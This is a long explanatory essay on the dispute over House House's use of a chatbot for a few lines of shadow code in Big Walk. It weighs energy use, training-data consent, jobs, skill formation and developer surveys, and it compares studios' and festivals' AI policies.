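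House House has not said how many questions it asked. If it asked a reasoning model 500 questions, they would have used 2.35 kilowatt-hours at 4.7 watt-hours each, or 17 kilowatt-hours at the top of the range. Five people at computers that draw 200 watts each use 8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. The chatbot's electricity would match between about two hours and two days of the studio's own computing, on a project that took six years. These figures leave out the energy for training the models and making the hardware, but the companies would have used that energy whether or not House House asked anything.

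Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use *E* watt-hours a day on AI, together they draw an average of *E*/24 gigawatts. Ten reasoning answers a day each, or 47 Wh per person, would come to about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, or 17 terawatt-hours a year. The research firm Gartner, whose forecast Bahi cites, expects servers built for AI to use about ten times as much energy in 2026.

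Some ways of programming with AI use far more energy. A coding agent is a program in which an LLM writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. One task given to an agent takes about 150 Wh, about 30 times as much as a reasoning answer. If 20 million programmers each gave agents 20 tasks a day, the agents would draw 2.5 gigawatts, more than the billion people asking their ten questions. So anyone who objects to AI on ecological grounds has good reason to care how much a studio used it and how.

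The energy figures support the jurors' narrower point about code. Generating one image takes about 1.2 Wh, less than a reasoning model typically uses to answer a question about a bug. A ban on generated art that still allows chatbot help with programming therefore needs a justification other than electricity use.

### Whose code trained the chatbot

Petit called even slight use of such tools stolen labour. Hawking wrote, more mildly, that asking ChatGPT for help isn't necessarily a victimless crime. Of the jurors' reasons, this one comes closest to supporting a rule without exceptions, because the wrong, if there is one, lies in how a company built the tool. House House took nothing further from the programmers whose code was in the training data when it asked its questions. But the studio benefited from what the company had already taken, and it is reasonable to refuse such a benefit at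 any size, just as many people would refuse stolen goods however little they were worth.

However, they wouldn't punish the two buyers equally. People who call something theft are saying that it is wrong, but not how serious it is. Petit seems to have thought so too, wanting the game to go without IGF honours but not to face a much harsher penalty.

American courts had only partly answered the legal questions by the middle of 2025. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. By 2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims but let them pursue one about breaches of open-source licences. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The same month, another judge ruled for Meta in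 *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors suing it had argued their case badly, but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. These rulings depended on how a company obtained its data and what harm the authors could prove, and House House has not said which company's chatbot it used.

A clear ruling wouldn't settle the jurors' objection, because the law can permit uses of people's work that they never agreed to. Consent is also more complicated for code than for paintings, because many programmers publish their work under open-source licences, which let others reuse it, usually on conditions such as giving credit. Those programmers agreed to some reuse, though hardly any of them can have been thinking of chatbots. The two sides could accept all these facts and still disagree about what a programmer owes to people whose work helped in a way that nobody can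 trace.

### Whether anyone lost work

It is hard to name anyone who lost work over the shadow fix, because House House turned to the chatbot only after its own programmers and a Unity engineer had failed to find a solution. The most likely candidate is a freelance graphics programmer whom the studio might have hired for a few days. House House could probably have afforded one, but without the chatbot it could also have settled for a plainer sunset, in which case no freelancer lost work.

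If 5,000 studios each used AI in place of three days of a specialist's work every year, specialists would lose 15,000 days of work a year, or full-time work for about 70 people. But studios would also use AI to fix some bugs that they would otherwise have left alone. Neither the signatories nor their critics have estimated the overall effect on employment.

Their concern about workers' power is more about the example House House sets. Its founders run their own studio, so presumably no boss was pressing them to use AI. But ten lines are enough to slightly weaken the position of an employee elsewhere who wants to refuse, because a manager can reply that even the makers of *Untitled Goose Game* ask a chatbot when they get stuck.

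### What programmers learn with AI help

The claim that AI use harms users' minds has decent evidence behind it, at least for people who are learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library called Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without. The 52 participants all completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic reported that the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to hope for such a result.

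*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reported a similar outcome in a trial with 55 participants. Those who had AI help scored 89% on the coding assessment, against 69% for those who worked unaided, but retained less. Twelve of the 29 with AI help could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 without it. The gap in retention had not changed 48 hours later.

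Other results are less worrying. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 23 studies and found a moderate gain in programmers' productivity and no statistically significant effect on learning. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers understood code about as well with AI as without it. However, their reaction times on a test of mental workload were 11.2% longer with AI, so they were working harder without noticing.

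House House's developers don't much resemble the people in these trials, because they worked hard on the problem before and after they asked the chatbot. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that mental effort, such as using the AI only for conceptual questions, preserved learning in Shen and Tamkin's trial. By that standard, the shadow fix probably didn't harm the developers, and it may have taught them something, since they ended up doing what Unity's engineer had thought impossible.

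The effect of the wider practice is much less certain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled trials can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI, while companies' usage data cover that scale but don't show what anyone learned. Someone who takes every bug to a chatbot from the start of a career may well never become good enough to judge its answers. But that is a worry about habitually asking before thinking, so it gives little support to a rule against ever asking. The loss also falls mainly on the programmer who chose to use the tool, which makes it an odd reason to deny the programmer's game a prize.

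### Would a search engine have been acceptable?

If House House had found the same ten lines on a programming forum, its developers would have copied and adapted them, as programmers have done for decades. It is hard to imagine a juror objecting. The studio would have put in the same work, and players would have got the same game. If the complaint about the chatbot is that House House didn't write the fix unaided, it fails because it would apply equally to code copied from a forum.

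Comparing a chatbot to a forum or a search engine doesn't answer the complaint about consent. People who answer questions on a forum have chosen to help, and often get thanks and a reputation for it. A search engine is more like a chatbot because it also copies pages without asking each author, but it sends readers to those pages, while a chatbot usually gives the answer without its sources. The comparison therefore answers some of the jurors' objections better than others, and people who offer it as a general defence are claiming too much.

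Later programmers can also find an answer posted on a forum, while an answer in a private chat helps only one person. That may be part of what the signatories meant by the information landscape. If programmers stop asking in public, the supply of public answers stops growing, and later programmers need chatbots more. One private question makes no visible difference, but a habit of asking privately might make a large one. House House did eventually describe its problem in public, and Parrish remarked that within hours people on social media had seemingly solved it without AI. The studio has not yet posted its own ten lines, which would be an easy way to add to the public supply.

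### Do small uses lead to larger ones?

Hawking called asking ChatGPT a question "the thin end of a very thick wedge". He borrowed part of the argument from the British critic Mark Fisher, who wrote about the feeling that capitalism has no conceivable alternative. On this view, the belief that AI is inevitable is self-fulfilling. Developers who expect everybody to use the tools see no point in refusing, so they use them too, and the next developer has even less reason to refuse. House House expressed much the same fear about its own disclosure.

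Tolerating small uses of AI could plausibly lead to larger ones, but there is little evidence that it does. The number of Steam games with AI disclosures has risen steeply, which shows that use is spreading but not that tolerance of small uses caused larger ones. Santos, a journalist who talks to many developers, has the impression that most programmers have at least dabbled with tools such as Claude Code, yet a comfortable majority of developers oppose AI art. If he is right, years of chatbot help with code have not worn down the resistance to generated pictures. Mike Cook found the same combination of views among the festival's judges.

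A slide into heavier AI use within programming seems more likely. A developer who has used a chatbot to explain an error will soon ask it for a snippet, and then for a whole feature, because each step uses the same tool and saves more time. House House's own figure, well under 0.1% of the code, suggests that its use had not progressed far by the time the game came out. But the studio had used chatbots only in the final stretch of development, so its next game will be a better test.

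House House's chatbot use could hardly have normalised AI use among other developers while it was private. It became an example because the studio reported it to the festival, the jurors argued about it and the press publicised it, and by then it was also a warning. Other developers may have learned that a few lines of AI-assisted code are shameful or, as Santos expects, only that it is unwise to mention them.

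### How clear is a rule of zero?

Even someone who doubts the wedge argument can prefer a bright line, a rule that requires no judgment to apply. A programmer who permits small uses can always decide that the next one is small, and probably will when a release date is close. Never asking a chatbot avoids that decision. Limits are awkward for juries too. If the festival allowed AI in 0.1% of a game's code, jurors would depend on the developer's own estimate, and someone would have to justify excluding a game with 0.2%.

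However, zero AI use is also hard to define. The pledge covers a developer who only had a chatbot explain an error, but Popular AI raises a harder case, in which a developer reads a forum answer that someone else wrote with AI help and then works out a solution independently. According to Santos, every game engine now has some kind of AI feature, so developers who want to avoid AI have to keep avoiding parts of their own software. Search engines often show an AI-generated answer above the results. The colleagues whom Unity's engineer consulted may also have asked a chatbot.

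No festival could enforce a rule that covered all of this. The natural rule is to ban only what a game's own developers knowingly asked a generative system to do. That rule is still much clearer than a percentage limit, and *Big Walk* breaks it. But anyone who supports it accepts that some AI use is too remote or too trivial to count, so they can't consistently say that the harms make every use unacceptable. They support the ban because it is practical, so it is fair to ask whether it works better than the alternatives.

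One practical drawback of disqualifying games for any trace of AI is that it encourages accusations, which are hard to disprove, particularly for code. According to a December 2025 *New York* magazine column quoted by Slashdot, anger over generative AI was already affecting games made without it.

### The case for judging by degree

Santos asks how much of a game's code an LLM has to write before it becomes an issue, and whether "an estimated 0.1%" is enough. He adds that most people would object to AI in 0.1% of the concept art, the writing or the voice acting. If people accept that share in code but not in art, they are judging mainly by the kind of work AI was used for rather than by the amount.

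One reason to treat code differently is that players never see it. Players do see a generated face, which replaces one that an artist would have made in a particular way. Code that decides which distant trees cast shadows is functional, and players notice it mainly when it fails. The signatories would answer that programming is creative. Santos has met programmers who consider all code art, and others who reserve the word for special cases such as the demoscene, where programmers create striking visuals with very small programs. But the jurors' argument doesn't require these ten lines to be art. They say that programmers' labour deserves respect, which can also be said of work that isn't art, such as plumbing.

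For a prize, whether the AI-assisted work was creative matters more than how much of it there was. If a design award honours only the design of a game, a faster sunset is almost irrelevant, and *Big Walk* should be judged on its puzzles. If the award also honours how a community thinks games should be made, a juror can reasonably count the use of a chatbot against the game. Neither view rests on a factual mistake, so measuring the code won't settle the disagreement.

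People who want less AI in games have a reason to judge by degree. Under the pledge, a studio that asked a chatbot one question loses the same 19 votes as a studio that generated its whole game. Once a developer has used AI, those votes give it no further reason to stop, whereas jurors who judged by degree would penalise each further use. A rule against any use gives its strongest incentive to developers who haven't started. Which approach would lead to less AI therefore depends on how many developers still use none, and the two sides have very different impressions of that number.

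A yes-or-no rule also ignores how much AI a game used. Sam Barlow called *Big Walk* an edge case compared with entries that used far more AI, but under the pledge Barlow can't reflect that difference when voting. A juror who considered the amount could still rank *Big Walk* below an equally good game made without AI and above a worse one full of generated art.

House House itself has followed something like an absolute rule. When it kept *Big Walk* off the Xbox, it presumably didn't consider whether one game would add too little to Microsoft's income to matter. A boycott depends on many people refusing together, each of whom could say that their own purchase was trivial. The signatories can say that they are doing the same thing. But the boycott movement that House House supports has a list of priority targets, so even organised refusal can involve deciding where the effort will do most good.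 The jurors could have concentrated on the entries with far heavier AI use and still objected to the rest.

### "It's what everyone does"

Cliff Bleszinski, who thought many if not all developers use AI, told critics of *Big Walk* to "get over themselves". GamesRadar+ took him to mean that people should accept AI use as a fact of life. Walker also thought AI use was nearly universal, but was only trying to explain how a thoughtful studio could have slipped into it. Petit replied that everyone doing it "doesn't mean we should be okay with it", and was precisely the reason to say no clearly.

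Petit is right about the logic. If AI causes the harms the jurors list, more users mean more harm, so the problem is worse if Bleszinski's claim is true. His claim fails as a defence of the tools but has more force as a complaint about fairness. If nearly every entrant uses AI and only some admit it, jurors who refuse the ones that admit it are partly selecting for dishonesty. According to Jay, the narrative designer Bruno Diaz noted on Bluesky the irony that the judges knew about the AI use in *Big Walk* only because House House had followed the festival's disclosure guidelines.

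That irony is also a problem for Petit's reply. Refusing *Big Walk* a prize sends a message to other developers, but it will change how they work only if they think someone would find out about their own use of AI. Nobody would find out about a few lines of code, so the refusal would mainly influence developers who already care what the jurors think. There may be many of these among independent developers, and Cook thinks rules are for them. Both sides of this exchange largely took Bleszinski's claim for granted.

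### A flogging, or a community at work?

Cook rejected the phrase "public flogging" and wrote on Possibility Space that the dispute was "exactly what is supposed to happen in creative communities". People who make and judge games were arguing about what their festival stands for, and some of them decided what they would not accept. Cook thought *Big Walk*'s use of AI was probably close to the smallest anyone will ever see in a game. This makes it a useful case to argue about, because a community that rejects even this much AI use has settled nearly every other case too.

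Walker and Cook were partly describing different things. The jurors wrote a restrained statement that named no game, and withholding a vote is an ordinary part of a juror's job, so it is hard to call what they did a flogging. But Walker told his colleagues that he was objecting to people who wanted to win "an internet battle of virtue" by hating the studio more than everyone else, and he thought there was a better way to persuade people. Cook's defence of communities doesn't cover strangers who had no part in the festival and wanted to see a studio suffer. Anyone who treats withholding an award and ruining a studio as separate matters can agree with Petit in opposing both the award and the ruin.

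Santos takes a similar position. He asks people to be angry in proportion to the offence, but also agrees with what he takes to be Cook's view, that *Big Walk* should be disqualified based on precedent. He goes too far when he writes that House House "undoubtedly crossed the IGF's line", because the festival had told its jurors to draw their own lines. But he is right that people can be lenient towards the developers without having to give their game a prize.

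## How common AI is in small studios, and what rules they can keep

Surveys of developers don't support Cliff Bleszinski and John Walker's belief that nearly everyone who makes games now uses AI. Of the two, only Bleszinski told people to accept it. In the best-known survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they didn't use AI at work. But a game falls under the jurors' pledge if one team member asked a chatbot one question, so the share of games affected is probably higher than the share of developers who use AI.

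### What developers say in surveys

*2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) is a survey of more than 2,300 people in the industry by GDC, the conference that hosts the IGF. Of those who answered, 36% used generative AI as part of their job. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, marketing agencies and support companies.

These users mostly kept AI out of the finished game. Among them, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for help with code, 35% for prototypes and 22% for testing or debugging. Only 19% generated assets, and 5% used it for features that players encounter. Of everyone surveyed, about 17% used AI for help with code and 7% used it to generate assets. House House's questions about bugs were therefore a fairly typical use of AI, though most developers reported not using it.

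Of the respondents, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% thought it was having a positive one. GDC warns that changes to the survey make most comparisons between years difficult, but a different mix of respondents is unlikely to be the only reason for such a steep rise. Negative views were nearly as common among programmers (59%) as among artists (64%). That gives some support to the jurors' refusal to make an exception for code, although the question was about generative AI in general and some programmers may have been thinking of generated art.

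GDC used AI for the report too, "sparingly", to sort the written answers by sentiment. House House chose the same adverb ten months later.

The survey is less helpful about small studios. About a fifth of the respondents worked alone or in companies of fewer than ten people, but GDC did not report their AI use separately. Over half of the respondents lived in the US. GDC also collected the answers in late 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

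Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* describes a separate survey of developers, which found 24% using generative AI in late 2024. That share then rose by 12 percentage points and fell by seven, which would make it about 29% in the latest round. Yet the share of new Steam games with an AI disclosure roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. The survey's recent drop is compatible with the growth on Steam if much of that growth comes from newcomers who could not have made a game without AI and whom industry surveys rarely reach. Developers may also have become less willing to admit to using AI. One designer told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash."

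Hobbyists who write new games for old Atari machines may be the one group in which nearly everyone uses AI. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) reports that the organiser of their annual awards, who goes by James, said the great majority of this year's developers had used AI to some degree, from testing to making entire games with no hand-typed code. This is one person's impression of a small scene, but he looks at every game released in the year.

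### From developers to games

If 30% of studio developers use AI and teams form at random, a solo developer has a 30% chance of using it. A team of five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one user, and a team of 20 is almost certain to include one.

AI users cluster in certain companies, because friends who start a studio together often agree about whether to use AI, and some employers forbid it. When GDC asked whether anyone at the respondent's company or department used generative AI, 52% said yes, 35% said no and 13% were unsure. The true figure may be higher, since people don't always know which tools their colleagues use.

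Bleszinski was therefore right to say "many" but wrong to say "all". Walker may have been closer to the truth, because he was talking about the year's best-loved games, many of which have large teams. Nobody has measured how common AI use is in small studios. A festival that excluded every game with any AI use would probably lose far more than the 30% of entries that the figure for individuals suggests, and would affect large teams more than solo developers.

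### Why small studios use AI

House House needed someone who understood how Unity decides which trees cast shadows. A company with hundreds of employees probably has someone like that. A studio of five can ask the engine's maker, post on a forum, hire a freelancer or try a chatbot. The chatbot is the cheapest option and usually the quickest.

*It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure* (Wen, 2026), an article for Edge's newsletter Knowledge, quotes an unnamed independent developer who says AI coding has been as big a change as freely available engines. The developer used to work on large teams, writing specifications to persuade engineers and producers of a feature and then waiting weeks to see it. Now they can try an idea in an afternoon and spend their time on why the game needs it. The comparison with engines is a good one, since *Big Walk* depends on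 Unity, without which five people would have had to write their own code for drawing shadows. But the jurors' objection about consent doesn't apply to engines.

Money also matters. A solo developer living on savings told GDC, "I can't compete without using AI to some extent", but refused to use any of its output as game assets. Another, in Germany, thought AI was acceptable for anything too big for one person with a few freelancers, because "it is worse to NOT make the game". House House, by contrast, could probably have afforded a specialist.

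The same shortage of money makes a scandal more damaging, because small studios can seldom buy much advertising and rely on festivals, streamers and the goodwill of people who recommend games to their friends. For some studios, this is a reason to avoid AI. Many developers treat doing without it as marketing as well as a matter of pride, according to Feedbagel's *Indie Game Developers Market Their Games as 'AI-Free' to Stand Out*. The studio Polygon Treehouse offers a "No Gen AI" seal that anyone can put on a game, though it hasn't tracked how many do.

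Osama Dorias, a creative director and one of the 19 signatories, told Wen that independent developers fear being left behind if they ignore AI, but that a stigma he considers deserved keeps most of them from using it. Dorias thought it unfair that House House had become the scapegoat when other entrants had also declared AI use to the IGF but not on Steam. He still stood by the pledge, and compared it to other reasons a juror might pass over a game, such as a huge team, bad leadership or questionable funding.

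If Dorias is right about the stigma, the pledge may discourage undecided studios from using AI. Robin Ward, who co-developed the remaster of the detective game *The Roottrees Are Dead*, suspects that House House would have been less likely to use a chatbot had it known beforehand that doing so ruled out a prize. The original version of Ward's game had art from Midjourney, an image generator. Human artists replaced all of it for the remaster, which was released on Steam. Ward respects the strictest standard, even though it would still count the remaster as an AI game because the artists used the generated pictures as a reference.

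### Why others refuse

Developers outside small studios also refuse to use generative AI. Wood (2026) collected the views of more than 30 developers for the GamesRadar+ article *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*. Their credits include games as large as *Marvel Rivals*, *Uncharted* and *Dragon Age*.

Some developers reject AI for the same reasons the jurors gave. Feedbagel quotes Alex Kanaris-Sotiriou of Polygon Treehouse as saying the decision was easy because using other people's work without permission is unfair. In GDC's survey, about 30% of some 1,600 written answers opposed using AI in any capacity, mostly because of the source of the training data, the systems' energy use and the threat to jobs.

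Other developers don't want AI to do work they enjoy. The owner of an established Norwegian studio told GDC that it had no use for tools that create assets, "because creating the game is what gives us joy". A contributor to *Do Our Opinions of Generative AI in Games Really Matter?*, a thread on the Godot game engine's forum, said that using AI would take away that enjoyment, and preferred to ask people there for help.

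This reason would still hold if AI companies paid for all their training data and ran entirely on solar power. It also suits small studios, whose founders often gave up better pay to make things themselves. But it is a reason for one's own conduct and gives no grounds for complaint about anyone else's. It applies to some tasks more than others, since someone who loves modelling banksias may get very little joy from spending a third week on a shadow bug.

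The game workers' branch of the British union IWGB has made a broader version of the claim. In a manifesto written with other European unions, it calls work done with generative AI less desirable, fulfilling and educational than the same work without it, and objects to AI at any stage of development, including early concept art. Wen finds this debatable for developers with fewer resources. The union has employees in mind, whose managers may impose the tools on them. About 6% of respondents to GDC's survey said their company made AI mandatory. A Ukrainian artist who called AI theft added, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

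### AI that comes with other tools

Code editors have long suggested completions for variable names, and many now use an LLM to suggest the rest of a line or the next ten lines. The suggestion appears in grey as the programmer types, and pressing a key adds it to the program. A programmer may accept several of these a day without deciding to "use AI", and is unlikely to keep a record. Some game engines also include assistants that answer questions and write scripts in the same window where the developer builds the scene.

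In GDC's figures, ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool, used by 74% of AI users. Smaller shares used tools offered inside programs that many studios already had, with 22% using Microsoft Copilot, 15% the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 13% Generative Fill, a feature of Adobe's image software.

AI answers in search engines are harder to avoid. The Godot contributor who preferred human help complained that Google showed answers from its Gemini model whether or not users wanted them. Another user replied that adding a short term to the query would remove them. Few people will remember to do that for every search over several years, and a programmer who reads the generated answer gets much the same help as one who asks a chatbot.

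AI can also enter a game through things that the studio buys. Small teams usually license some sound effects or textures, or pay outsiders for music, translation or a trailer, and they don't see how the supplier made them. A studio can ask for a promise in the contract that no AI was used, and for sketches or project files, which are tedious to fake. For a ten-dollar asset pack from an online shop, it will probably have to take the seller's word.

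Tools also change during a project. A studio that checked its tools only in 2020 would not know what was in the versions it was using in 2026.

### How existing policies would treat the shadow fix

In GDC's survey, 78% of respondents said their employer had a policy on AI use. AI was optional for 28%, while 22% could use selected tools and 16% could use none. Smaller groups had to use AI or could use only their company's own tools. Another 15% said their employer had no policy, and House House admitted in November that it didn't have one either.

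Panic, the publisher of *Big Walk*, also makes the Playdate, a small handheld console. In April 2026, four months before *Big Walk* came out, Panic stopped accepting games with AI-generated art, audio, music, text or dialogue in the Catalog, the Playdate's online shop. According to Engadget's *Panic says the Playdate Catalog won't accept games made with generative AI*, developers can still use AI for help with code, but Panic labels the game and says how far they used it. Panic's example of a label is "Lua debugging", which refers to the console's programming language. Games that Panic had already approved can stay, with a label.

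Panic has stricter rules for the Playdate's third season, a collection of games that it releases itself. Developers of these games may not use AI for art, music, writing or code. The rules may be stricter because the previous season included a game whose developer used AI for writing and coding. Time Extension's *The Playdate Has Had Enough Of All This Generative AI Nonsense* (2026) reports that Panic also names the kinds of system it means, and leaves out of its definition the hand-written routines that control characters, which developers have called "AI" for decades. There is no sign that Panic applied either set of rules to *Big Walk*, which doesn't run on a Playdate.

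Tim Bender, head of the strategy-game publisher Hooded Horse, has put a ban on AI assets into its contracts. In an interview that the blogger Josh Griffiths quotes, Bender also advises developers not to use generative AI anywhere in the process, because a developer who would never want a generated picture in the finished game may still use one as a placeholder, and placeholders get left in. *Clair Obscur* lost two prizes this way. The publisher Aggro Crab, which co-developed the hit *Peak*, dislikes generated pictures even in a pitch and, according to the headline of Kerr (2026), *Fledgling indie publisher Aggro Crab is over generative AI*, would rather see a terrible drawing in MS Paint.

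Larian, the large Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, promised to keep AI output out of the finished version of its next game, *Divinity*, but used AI while developing it. When the studio revealed the game, its head, Swen Vincke, said that staff used AI for concept art and placeholder text. Players were angry anyway, according to Nintendo Life, and Vincke conceded that the tools didn't speed up the work. The Japanese company Level-5 made a looser promise after viewers objected to AI video in one of its presentations. *AI映像が物議醸したレベルファイブ発表会について日野社長が謝罪* (いわし, 2026) reports that the company's president said no "careless" AI output would go into released games. Nobody can check whether Level-5 keeps that promise, because the company decides what counts as careless.

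Games Without AI, an online showcase that ran on Steam until 6 December, bars AI-generated art, music and voices. People asked from the start about AI-generated code. According to ずんこ。 (2026), in *「“生成AIを使わない”インディーゲームショーケース」の運営が生成AIを多用？*, the organisers answered on their website that they don't investigate this because they can't know for certain whether a developer generated code. They do reject a game if its developer has publicly admitted generating code with AI.

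The table applies these rules to House House's ten lines.

| Policy | What it forbids | How someone could check | The shadow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playdate, season three | AI in art, music, writing or code | Inspect the assets; take the developer's word on code | Forbidden |
| Hooded Horse contracts | AI assets | Inspect the assets; ask for sketches and working files | Allowed, but against Bender's advice |
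| Larian's promise | AI output in the finished game | Keep a list of placeholders and confirm that each is gone | Unclear, because the adapted lines are in the game |
| Playdate Catalog | AI art, audio, music, text and dialogue | Inspect the assets; take the developer's word on code | Allowed, with a label |
| Games Without AI | AI art, music and voices, and any AI code the developer has admitted to | Inspect the assets; search for public statements | Allowed before 10 November, probably rejected afterwards |

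The showcase's rule is the worst of these for encouraging honesty, because if two developers pasted in the same AI-generated snippet, only the one who mentioned it would lose a place. The organisers were open about what they couldn't find out, but they presumably felt they could hardly accept a game whose developer had announced using AI.

The rule for the Playdate Catalog would have suited *Big Walk* best, though it would not satisfy the 19 jurors. Shoppers would have seen a label such as "shadow debugging" on release day, and people like Parrish, who wanted to make up their own minds, could have done so. The label still depends on the developer's honesty, but the developer has less to lose by telling the truth because the game stays on sale.

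The title of Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) goes on to make the usual criticism of a total ban, that the publisher should have banned bad uses instead. Somebody would still have to decide which uses are bad, and after a month House House's admirers have not agreed on one.

### Three events that ran into trouble

On 13 November 2026, three days after House House's statement, a group of game writers within the International Game Developers Association gave up its own game jam, an event at which people make small games in a short time. It had organised the jam with the company Arcweave, whose writing tool participants were to use. In *An Update Regarding the 2026 Arcjam* (IGDA Game Writing SIG, 2026), the organisers explain that members and judges had objected to generative AI features in the tool. They had worked happily with Arcweave the year before,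 when participants submitted over 100 games, and had not checked the tool again. They called this a failure and apologised.

The writers offered to run the jam without Arcweave, but the company declined because changing the submission format so close to the date would have caused problems. Arcweave kept the jam under the same rules, with more than 200 people already signed up, and the writers left. Their departure may have made a point, but all the participants could still use the tool.

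They also adopted a new rule never to partner with a tool that has any generative AI features. This is easy to check when signing but harder to maintain, since a supplier can add such a feature in any update. The rule applies even if nobody uses the feature. The group still posts on Facebook, X and LinkedIn, whose owners all offer generative AI. This doesn't break the rule because those companies aren't its partners, but the rule is workable only because it doesn't cover every service the group uses.

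Games Without AI had a more embarrassing problem, because the showcase's own organiser, Dev Land Marketing, was accused of using AI. On 4 December the marketing firm Pirate PR suggested that pictures in an old Dev Land newsletter were AI-generated, and asked to see how the artist had made them. Dev Land deleted the posts. Pirate PR competes with Dev Land to sell marketing to independent developers, but it was right. Three days later the organisers apologised for using Canva, a design program, and in effect admitted using its AI features, according to 稲川 (2026), in *生成AI不使用”掲げるショーケースの運営、一部にAI使用を実質的に認め謝罪。「もう一度チャンスをください」*.

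The showcase's organizers said the generated pictures had nothing to do with the showcase, whose art and animation were all made by volunteers, and asked for another chance. They had not technically broken their own rule, which applied to the games. But while asking developers to do without generated art, they had used it in their own business, apparently through a feature of the design program Canva. Dev Land Marketing promised never to use Canva's AI again, except for editing video.

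James could not find a workable rule for the Atari Homebrew Awards and cancelled the ninth edition on 23 November, telling fellow enthusiasts that he "saw no path forward" (McFerran, 2026, *'I Saw No Path Forward'*). He wanted to honour games that people had coded themselves, and considered three rules. Excluding all AI would have shut out talented programmers who had perhaps used it only for a chore like entering data. Admitting everything would have put games that an LLM wrote in days against games that took someone months. Setting a threshold would have required James to measure how much of each game was AI's work. Some developers were releasing several games a week, and because the awards considered every release without requiring developers to enter, there was no entry form on which to ask about AI use.

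A studio has an easier task than any of these organisers, who have to detect what strangers did. It only has to agree on what five people will do and remember it.

### Questions for a studio of five

The answers below are from an imaginary studio that wants no AI-generated content in its game but lets its programmers ask a chatbot when they are stuck. A stricter studio would need to answer the same questions.

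1. What counts as generative AI? LLMs, and programs that generate pictures, sound, video or voices, including the ones inside other software. Spell-checkers don't count, and neither does code that the team writes to control characters or build levels.
2. What do we never use it for? Anything that a player or customer sees, hears or reads. That includes placeholders, pitches, trailers, the shop page and newsletters.
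3. When may a programmer ask a chatbot? After reading the documentation, asking the rest of the team and, where possible, asking in public.
4. May its code go into the game? Short snippets may, if the programmer can explain every line to a colleague. Whole features may not. A snippet stays on the record as AI-assisted however thoroughly someone rewrites it.
5. Which features do we switch off? Automatic suggestions in the code editor, to begin with. One person goes through the list of tools every three months and before any partnership.
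6. What do we ask of other people? Contractors sign a clause with the same rules and hand over their working files. We don't buy assets from sellers who won't say how they made them.
7. What do we write down? One line for each use, with the date, the tool, the question and the code that changed.
8. Who can allow an exception? Two people, neither of whom has the bug. Nobody can allow one to the second rule.
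9. Whom do we tell? Everyone, on the day of release and in the same words, whether or not the shop asks.
10. What happens if one of us breaks a rule? We take out whatever we can and correct the public statement.

In such a studio, the entry for the shadow fix might read: "Asked a chatbot how to limit shadow distance behind the camera. Changed its suggestion heavily. Ten lines, in URP." Writing fifty such entries, at two minutes each, would take less than two hours over the whole project. House House could then have published an exact count instead of an estimate, and players would have had it in August.

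The policy would not have won over the 19 jurors, because they consider even the third answer wrong. A studio that wants their votes has to answer "never", and should decide at the same time how to handle a bug that nobody on the team can fix. It could set aside money for a freelancer, or agree in advance to accept a plainer sunset.
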